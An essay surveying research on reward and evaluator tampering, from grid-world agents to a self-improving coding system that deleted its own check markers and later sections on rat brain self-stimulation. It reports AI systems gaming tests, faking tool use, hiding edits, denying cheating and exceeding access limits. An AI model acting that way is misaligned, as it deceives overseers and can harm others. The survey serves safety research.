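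Uesato and colleagues explain decoupled approval by comparing it with an impractical scheme in which a person rates each proposed action before the agent takes it, so the action can't corrupt its own rating. LeCun's planner has a similar protection, because the foundry robot's cost module scores predicted states before the robot acts. But the critic learns from costs recorded after the robot has acted, so the robot's actions could corrupt those costs, as the tampering agents' actions corrupted their feedback.

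### A camera that has to be blocked first

Agents that do not look ahead should be unable to tamper in ways that take several steps to prepare. *MONA* tests this in a grid where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can instead block the camera with a box, which disables a penalty, and then score twice.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results released with the original MONA work. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to block the camera and cheat 91.5 per cent of the time, and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. An agent trained with *MONA*, which combines a short horizon with approval from a far-sighted overseer, never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

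Those figures come from an algorithm that learns by trial and error. Most of the original experiments on this task instead used value iteration, which calculates the best action in every position from the complete rules of the grid. An agent that uses value iteration plans its tampering, at least in the sense that it calculates the value of tampering from a model. The short horizon therefore prevented this kind of tampering whether the agent would have planned it or found it by exploration.

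The horizon and the approval have different effects. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. But an agent with very noisy approval cheated more than one with none.

The overseer in the successful runs had perfect foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with networks trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so these agents may have avoided cheating only because they had learned very little.

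A short horizon also does not prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately, as the approval agents in REALab showed when they passed a block. It would protect the foundry robot only if the robot had no other source of foresight. *MONA* gets its foresight from the overseer, but LeCun's robot gets it from the critic, so shortening the planner's search would give the critic more influence over the robot's choices.

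### A fixed drive with a reset button

Unlike a score that can rise forever, LeCun's drives for heat and battery charge offer nothing more to gain once the robot is cool and fully charged. This limits the benefit of tampering with them, but it may not make them safe from tampering.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a fixed reward function based on three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent's total drive is D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃², and its reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Over an episode these rewards add up to

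(D at the start) − (D at the end),

which can never be more than 0.75, the starting value. The agent also gets a separate reward of up to 1 for completing its task, which in the main experiment was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the reward function stays the same and correctly rewards the drop in needs, even though the agent has done nothing to meet them. The agent learned the main task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. It learned a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it.

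The agent earned less reward by giving up on the task than it could have earned by completing it. An agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for the main task, the agent could have earned at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then completing the task.

The agent didn't really learn to tamper. Its choices were still almost random after two million steps. With seven actions available, a random agent would use the reset on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents used it on between 6 and 27 per cent, depending on how fast the needs grew and on a technical setting. Metoyer concludes that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task. The reset relieved the agent's needs so easily that it seems to have removed the incentive to go to the door.

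A small penalty for each reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with 0.1 it learned the task in all 20. Metoyer had predicted before the experiment that 0.1 would be too small.

The learning algorithm in these runs was model-free, meaning it learned by trial and error without predicting what its actions would do. Metoyer also used value iteration to find the best behaviour in a smaller, simplified grid, where the agent had only two needs because the need to see new views was removed. The resulting plan used the reset once or twice, depending on how fast the needs grew, and still went to the goal. The resets added only 0.012 to 0.048 to the total reward.

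This is fairly good news for a planner with fixed, bounded drives, since it would have little reason to abandon its work to tamper. But the planner in the experiment did tamper, even though it scored the future with a fixed reward function, because that function read a stored number the agent could change. If the foundry robot's module read the battery's charge from a register in memory, the robot's planner would have the same reason to overwrite the register. To avoid this, the module would have to assess the battery's state as predicted by the world model.

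### Language models that could raise their own scores

The agents described so far could learn about rewards, training and computers only from their experience in a grid or a room full of apples. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about all three, so they might identify a chance to tamper without first finding it by chance.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly, starting with flattering a user's political views and progressing to editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. They then gave the model a new task in which it could see and edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the code's tests so that the edit would go unnoticed. A model trained only to be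 helpful, without the dishonest tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials.

The rate is about 1 in 730, which is low for a model that had been rewarded for cheating at every earlier stage. The result is important because training had never rewarded the model for editing its reward code, so it can't have learned to do this by trial and error. It extended a general habit of cheating to a mechanism it had not encountered before.

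Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models a much easier way to raise their reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In the first condition, the model graded each of its answers and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it also graded itself, but its reward depended on an external score. In the third, its reward again depended on the external score, and it did not grade itself.

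When Llama's grades of its own work set its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the external score set the reward. Llama's grades exceeded the true quality by about 0.92 on average when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. So only around 0.37 of the inflation came from the model's control over its reward, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence.

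Grade inflation was much lower, about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews, where it is clear whether an answer is right. Mistral still got about three-quarters of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper and do its task at the same time. To tamper in this experiment, the model only had to write a higher number, which it could easily discover by exploration over 500 rounds of training. The clearest practical lesson is that a system's grades of its own work shouldn't be used to train it.

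*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grids, which DeepMind researchers designed in 2017 to test for unsafe behaviour, into text for language models. In one grid, which is about tampering, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The agent's observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and a hidden score counts those that are.

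Without any training on the grid, GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4. GPT-4.1-mini got 10.7 and 3.6, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got 7.8 and 3.8. Another version of the Qwen model got 5.0 on both, so it showed no sign of using the bucket. The highest possible observed reward is about 55, so none of the models came close to exploiting the bucket fully.

It is hard to know what the models were trying to do. The prompt showed them the grid and the available actions but did not mention tomatoes, rewards or a goal, so a model could have wandered into the bucket without understanding it. Scores can also be misleading. On another grid, which tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an object it could collect and walked into it.

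Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, and found that training widened the gap between observed reward and hidden score in two grids. In one, a boat-racing task, the models moved back and forth over a single rewarding tile and never completed a lap. These two grids test whether an agent exploits a badly chosen reward or an absent supervisor, and neither lets it alter the reward mechanism. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models on the tomato grid.

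### Whether training makes a model seek reward

In all these experiments, an agent that tampers might be seeking reward, or it might be repeating behaviour that training has strengthened. In his post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner favours the second explanation. He argues that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation came just before it, so an agent trained this way need not want reward.

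Turner imagines someone training an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's processing at those moments is about rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens that processing. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. Pressing it would only make the AI more inclined to press buttons in future, which its training hasn't made it care about. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

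The argument is strongest when an agent has never tampered during training. The standard agent in REALab did tamper during training, and the reward that followed strengthened the habit, as Turner's account would predict. The argument is also weaker when thinking about the reward helps the agent earn it. A model that learns to program by passing automatic tests will often do better if it reasons about what the tests check. Training would then strengthen its thoughts about the grader, as it strengthened the other AI's thoughts about bins.

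Behaviour alone usually can't show which of these has happened, since a model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a good grade will act identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these goals by changing what the model believes. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, make two copies of a model and train them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. If the two copies behave differently, the cause must be their beliefs about the grader and the leadership, and the direction of the difference shows which of the two the model follows.

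The researchers chose this method because a capable model that read about the grader's preferences in a prompt might suspect it was being tested. The documents also had to include someone whose preferences conflicted with the grader's, because in early trials with only one party's preferences, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without the tool. The percentages show how often each version broke its promise:

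| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found a similar pattern with harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, the model on average sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were just more easily influenced by what they had read.

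Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of programming style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. For the cheating and original versions of Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points respectively.

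When the researchers checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, it wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader in three of four tests. They had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so failing to find reward-seeking in a new model could just mean that the documents hadn't worked. The evidence that reward-seeking rose during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

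Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained models don't care what gets rewarded. The late version of o3 often broke its word when it believed that the grader would approve and the company's leaders would not. The results are compatible with Turner's account of how training works, since thoughts about graders kept leading to reward and training may have strengthened them for that reason. Turner warns against assuming that reward becomes the goal, but the o3 results suggest that something close to this can happen.

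But the promise-breaking test gave the model no way to alter how it was graded, so it can't show whether a model that does what a grader rewards would also take control of the grader. The measure also can't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or for some other reason, such as to avoid further changes to itself. A model with another goal might leave the grader alone, or might interfere with it only when that served the goal. Denison's experiment gave models access to the reward code, and even a model with a history of cheating rarely used it.

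In LeCun's design, this dispute applies only to the configurator and the Mode-1 policy. Like o3, they could come to depend on something other than what the engineers intended.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests a planner that has a learned world model, a frozen cost module and an understanding of its own hardware. The planners in *AIXIJS* could predict what the blue tile would do, but they counted whatever reward they would receive afterwards. The agents in REALab could physically reach their reward, but they learned by trial and error. Uesato and colleagues discuss current-objective agents as a possible solution to tampering but did not include one in their comparison. Metoyer's value-iteration planner had a fixed reward function and a way to tamper, but it was given a complete set of rules, and its only "hardware" was two numbers and a reset action.

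REALab's blocks would be a good starting point for the missing test. Researchers could give an agent a frozen cost function and use the blocks to carry the function's output to the planner and to the memory that trains the critic. The agent would first have to learn, by watching or handling the blocks, that moving them changes the recorded cost. They could then compare a planner that scores every predicted step with the frozen function against one that relies on a critic for the later steps.

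If the analysis of LeCun's equations is right, the planner without a critic should leave the blocks alone. The planner with a critic should start moving them once the critic has trained on enough records from times when the blocks were out of place, and should stop if the researchers recompute the stored costs with the working function. If the planner without a critic also moved the blocks, this would count against the strongest argument for the fixed module, because it would mean that scoring the future with today's cost function isn't enough to prevent tampering.

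## Tampering seen in self-improving and deployed AI agents

Nobody has run that test, but an experiment with a system built to improve its own code accidentally covered part of it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the system a fixed, hidden scoring procedure, and one version got a perfect score without solving the problem.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself

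Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their system tries each change and measures the result. It starts with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it, which other researchers call the harness. The harness includes the prompts, the tools for running commands and editing files, and the steps the model follows. The system changes the harness and leaves the language model frozen.

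At each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which creates a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code. After 80 iterations, the share of problems solved on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents could rewrite their own code but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

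### The variant that removed the markers

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues instead asked the system to find changes that would stop its underlying model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from inventing its use of tools. The model sometimes did this when its input grew very long. It would write that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run none.

To detect invented tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the harness add special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own plain text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three programming problems, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations. An agent that avoided them entirely could earn up to 1 more if the model used tools in every call. The final score was the average for the three problems, so the maximum was 2. The researchers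 hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and told it not to change the markers.

The run lasted 150 iterations. Variant 96 made legitimate progress and scored 1.67, the second-highest score. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use to make made-up tool use easier to detect. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run.

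Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, so the check could no longer recognise an invented tool call, but the underlying problem remained. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and found that it happened more often when they did not hide the checking functions.

### A working check that no longer measures anything

The checking functions in this run stayed fixed, as an immutable cost module should. The agent did not rewrite them or replace their output, and they would have given the same log the same score at any point in the run. But the agent wrote the code that produced the log, which is input tampering. This is the closest observed parallel to a frozen cost that stays intact but no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

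LeCun's cost module has a similar weakness. Retraining the perception module or the world model could make a frozen drive return a low cost even while someone was being hurt, and an engineer who inspected the drive would find nothing wrong with it.

Hiding the functions seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. This is a concern for a design valued partly because engineers can read its cost module. A self-modelling agent might read the module too and learn what it doesn't measure.

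LeCun's planner applies its cost module to predicted states before the robot acts, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine applied its checks to agents after it had built them. Variant 114 is evidence that a fixed evaluator needs inputs that the agent does not control. It is not evidence against the protection that current-objective evaluation offers, because nothing scored the edit in advance by predicting that the model would keep inventing tool calls.

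Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. If that part relied on a log written by the agent, it would have approved variant 114. The part would need its own record of which tools had run, perhaps from the operating system. In this case, people could at least trace the perfect score to a few deleted lines, because the archive records every modification.

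### Tampering that no agent planned

There is little evidence that variant 114's parent understood the check and set out to defeat it. The parent could not see the checking functions, and a comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a programmer might also make while tidying up. But the parent had instructions to leave the markers alone, so it either ignored them or failed to see that they applied.

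Selection could have produced the same result without any intention to cheat. If 1 edit in 100 breaks the check by accident, the chance of at least one break in 150 iterations is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The broken variant gets a top score, while a variant with the check intact has to solve a hard problem to score as well. The system favours high-scoring parents, so the broken variant is also more likely to have offspring, which will lack the markers too.

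The foundry robot's manufacturer could make this mistake even if the robot couldn't modify itself. Suppose its engineers train 150 versions of the perception module and keep the one with the lowest average intrinsic cost in trials. They might choose the version that is worst at noticing burning legs. The cost module would be frozen throughout, and no part of the robot would have planned anything.

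Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models, in which the agents could exploit an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If agents in a self-improving system could read one another's code, engineers might have to hide a variant like 114 from later agents as well as reject it.

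### An audit of five systems

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits of this kind in the published records of five systems. Their broad definition of harness tampering includes changes that make an agent appear better without making it more capable, and changes that violate requirements such as limits on access or the completeness of records. In one example, most of the change is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

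Four of the systems, ADAS, AFlow, HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, improve their own harnesses. The fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research. Its agents modify the files and settings they work with, but it does not evolve its harness. Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to identify any tampering in the changes made in each iteration.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still active in the final best agent |
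|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. Wang and colleagues calculated it by tracing the ancestors of each run's best agent and counting the findings that agent had inherited. They could not do this with the ADAS records. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten iterations were still active at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations, so an engineer who reviewed only the latest change would miss them. AFlow's runs were much shorter, and several of its final agents had no findings.

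The systems also differed in what they altered. In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the findings concerned code that evaluates results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30 per cent concerned code that records results, the kind of code variant 114 changed. Variant 114 is probably not among the findings, because the audit covered only the main runs from each system's original paper.

### How far to trust the auditor

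Wang and colleagues tested Luna before using it by having another model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. One edit in each pair was tampering, and the other was a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits.

The published rates could be too low, because Luna missed a quarter of the tampering. They could also be too high, because Luna wrongly flags 6.3 per cent of harmless edits, and the published rates apply to whole iterations, which may contain many edits. If each clean iteration contained three edits and Luna judged each edit independently, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.937³, or about 18 per cent, of clean iterations, which is roughly AFlow's entire published rate.

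False alarms are less likely to explain the highest rates. By the same calculation, false alarms alone would produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.1 per cent only if every iteration contained about 15 harmless edits, and ADAS's 84.6 per cent only if every iteration contained nearly 30. The harmless edits in the test were also designed to look like tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. It is reasonable to believe that tampering was common in these systems, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

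The breakdown by type is less reliable because Luna correctly identified the affected part of the improvement process for only 40.2 per cent of the inserted tampering, counting missed edits as errors.

The audit also can't show how much of the tampering was deliberate. Wang and colleagues defined their categories by how the code differed before and after a change, not by what the model intended or whether the change helped it. An agent that deletes a record through careless programming therefore counts the same as one that forges a score. In either case, engineers should expect a system that can edit its own evaluation and records, and that keeps whichever changes score well, to damage them.

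### Models that know the user would object

A model's written reasoning can come closer to showing what it was thinking. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, monitored this reasoning during its tests and used it to catalogue the models' cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the models knew that the user did not intend them to cheat, and did it anyway.

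This makes it hard to explain all the cheating as mistakes. But deliberate cheating does not necessarily mean that a high score is the model's goal in itself, since cheating might just be the quickest way to finish the task.

*Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent replication using RE-Bench, METR's collection of AI research tasks. OpenAI's o3 had to optimise a training program, and an AI judge found that it cheated in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but adding an instruction more specific to the situation reduced the number of runs with cheating to three out of ten. The rates are uncertain with so few runs, but a difference this large would be surprising if the instruction had no effect. The model also showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated, so the instruction may have worked by giving it a better idea of what the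 evaluator wanted.

A score can also be misleading when nobody cheats. METR gave an AI agent real programming tasks and found that its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. The tests were intact but did not measure everything that mattered. LeCun's cost module could have the same flaw from the start.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash,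 cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs.

These figures cover more than tampering. Faisal explains that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes interfering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was harmful but did not interfere with the scorer.

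The low rates for the best models show that a very capable agent need not cheat often, but even a low rate is a problem for a system that runs continuously. At 0.8 per cent, an agent would cheat about eight times in a thousand similar tasks, and if the system kept its highest-scoring variants, it might keep those eight.

Instructions can reduce cheating, but they may also change how a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1 per cent of attempts succeeded honestly. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from files belonging to the evaluation system.

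Kouremetis then tried a strict prompt that listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation system. These models had no need to alter the check, because a stolen flag passes it just as one obtained legitimately does.

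Models may also conceal what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Engineers therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it has interfered with its evaluator.

Reports from ordinary users, by contrast, rarely describe tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, collected from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 1.2 per cent of them as tampering with tests and 2.4 per cent as faking a metric, compared with 43.4 per cent as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are much more likely to notice and report a missing folder than a test that the agent has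 quietly weakened.

### Working around restrictions

Agents also get round barriers unrelated to scoring. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups the behaviour of the company's Claude models into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

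Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

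That false information makes it hard to judge what Claude intended. That explanation does not apply to a separate test by the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, some of which affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

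Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". If that diagnosis is right, an agent with no interest in its own score could still disable a safeguard simply because the safeguard kept it from finishing a task.

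A fixed cost module could be such a safeguard. Suppose the foundry robot's heat drive keeps it from delivering a casting on time. A planner that gave the drive its full weight would count the robot's burning legs against any plan to disconnect the drive. But the configurator and the Mode-1 policy are trained networks, like the Claude models, and either could learn to treat the drive as an obstacle.

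The incidents are weak evidence of how an agent would behave towards a module it could not alter, because in each reported case the agent got past the barrier. An agent that tried and failed would have done no damage, and its attempt might never have been reported publicly.

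## What brains show about fixed drives in creatures that understand them

People have drives they didn't choose, and many of them know enough about the brain to influence those drives directly. In his 2022 paper, LeCun likens the intrinsic cost module to the amygdala, which helps to produce fear and other emotions, and Meta AI quotes him describing the module as the place "where basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside". Human behaviour is therefore some guide to what a planner might do once it understands its own cost module.

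A newborn cries when hungry, likes sugar and pulls its foot away from a pin largely because of its genes. Much of this behavior depends on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also regulate thirst and body temperature. The child must learn what leads to food or pain. *The Neurobiology of Addiction* describes such learning in drug users, who may feel a drug-like euphoria just from seeing the place where they usually take the drug. In LeCun's design, the inborn reactions would belong to the intrinsic cost and the learned expectations to the critic.

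The amygdala is an awkward match for a module that never learns. A rat that has repeatedly heard a tone before an electric shock will freeze when it hears the tone alone, and it needs its amygdala to learn this. The hypothalamus and brainstem are probably closer to what LeCun has in mind.

### What the rats did

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats would press a lever to send current into their own brains. They discovered this by accident. In a 1956 article quoted on HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalled that an electrode had missed its target in one rat, which then kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a shock.

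The 1954 experiment used 15 rats with electrodes in different places, according to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. Four had electrodes in the septal area, towards the front of the brain. They responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time while the lever delivered current, and 6 to 21 per cent of the time when it didn't. A rat with an electrode in the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, responded 6 per cent of the time with the current on, and three rats with electrodes elsewhere didn't respond at all.

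These percentages are the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. A rat could therefore score 100 per cent with as few as 120 presses an hour. Olds and Milner still wrote that the control this reward gave them over the septal rats was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in animal research.

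Later accounts often exaggerate the experiment. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, describes the rats as pressing thousands of times an hour. The first rat Olds tested with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds, or roughly 720 times an hour. The higher rates come from later work with electrodes in other parts of the brain. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates of about 5,000 an hour for the back of the hypothalamus and up to 7,000 for part of the midbrain, but only about 200 for the front of the forebrain.

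The rats in the 1954 experiment ate normally outside the test box, although a French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon describes a rat with a septal electrode that no longer takes the time to eat. When Olds later gave rats unlimited access to the lever, those with septal electrodes slowed down. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in 24 hours. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no such satiation. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to the lever.

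Some rats gave up food or endured pain to get brain stimulation. Olds starved one rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and brain stimulation halfway down the right one. The rat always stopped at the stimulation point and never went on to the food. In another test, well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a stimulation lever, and endured far more painful foot shocks than hungry rats would accept for food.

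Rats have also chosen brain stimulation over food, even when this led to starvation, in a series of studies cited in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*. They were stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the hypothalamus. The paper argues that its own results refute the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. Its rats received continuous current in the same tract for up to six weeks, lost some weight at first, and then gained weight steadily. But they received the current whatever they did, so they never had to choose between stimulation and food. The experiment shows that the current did them little lasting harm, but it did not test what a rat will neglect to get it.

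Rats also don't always seek as much current as they can get. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows how two rats behaved when each had two levers. Both levers delivered stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. Over several hours, each rat switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. This may be because a stronger current spreads further through the brain. Olds found that increasing the current in the middle of the hypothalamus could temporarily reduce pressing, apparently because it had reached cells whose stimulation is unpleasant.

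In all these experiments the electrode produced the effect of a reward without the food or sex that would normally cause it, much as a spliced wire could send a zero to the foundry robot's planner. The rats discovered this by accident, because Olds placed the pedal where a rat would step on it about 25 times in the first hour even if pressing it had no effect. After the first stimulation, a rat with a well-placed electrode began searching the box eagerly, and within a minute or two it learned to use the pedal.

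Later, the rats could act on an expected reward. In a maze with stimulation at the end, their first run on the first day took more than 100 seconds on average. Their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds, although they had not yet received any stimulation on those days. They had learned where the reward was, but had presumably learned nothing about electrodes.

### Drives that do not stay fixed

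Olds also found that the value of the same current depended on the animal's state. At one setting, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full. A castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain, pressed for a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high but ignored even 55 microamperes when it was low. Hunger and testosterone tended to have opposite effects, so where hunger increased pressing, testosterone usually reduced it. *Food Deprivation, Estrogen Levels and Self-Stimulation in the Female Rat* found that in females the relation between the effects of hunger and oestrogen changed with the stage of the reproductive cycle.

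This doesn't necessarily mean that the drives themselves had changed. A fixed function can give different outputs for different inputs. LeCun's robot, for example, would value a charger more when its battery was low, with no change to its cost module. But ageing and the hormones of puberty also alter the brain cells that do the evaluating, and no input could alter an immutable module in that way. Repeated drug use can also make receptors less responsive, though not every effect of a drug fades. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that morphine still enhanced rats' self-stimulation after several weeks of increasing doses.

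A brain's drives are also poorly isolated. Blood carries a drug from the arm to the hypothalamus, and a surgeon can reach almost any part of the brain with a wire. Even the amygdala, which LeCun chose for his comparison, can be manipulated. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* describes rats that licked an empty bottle when each lick activated cells in part of the amygdala, although earlier evidence was mixed on whether activating them is rewarding. Brains can therefore show what happens when a creature can reach its own drives, but not whether an engineer could put those drives out of reach.

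### People with a dial

The clearest human case is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986; partly reproduced in Mind Hacks, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008) reports that she began to stimulate herself compulsively after finding that the current produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she used the device all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

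She also frequently tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Unlike a rat, she presumably knew that the sensations came from a machine, but that didn't stop her. Nor did the fact that her capacity for sexual pleasure was inborn, since the current acted on that capacity. A creature can therefore tamper with the mechanism behind a drive even when the drive is as fixed as biology allows.

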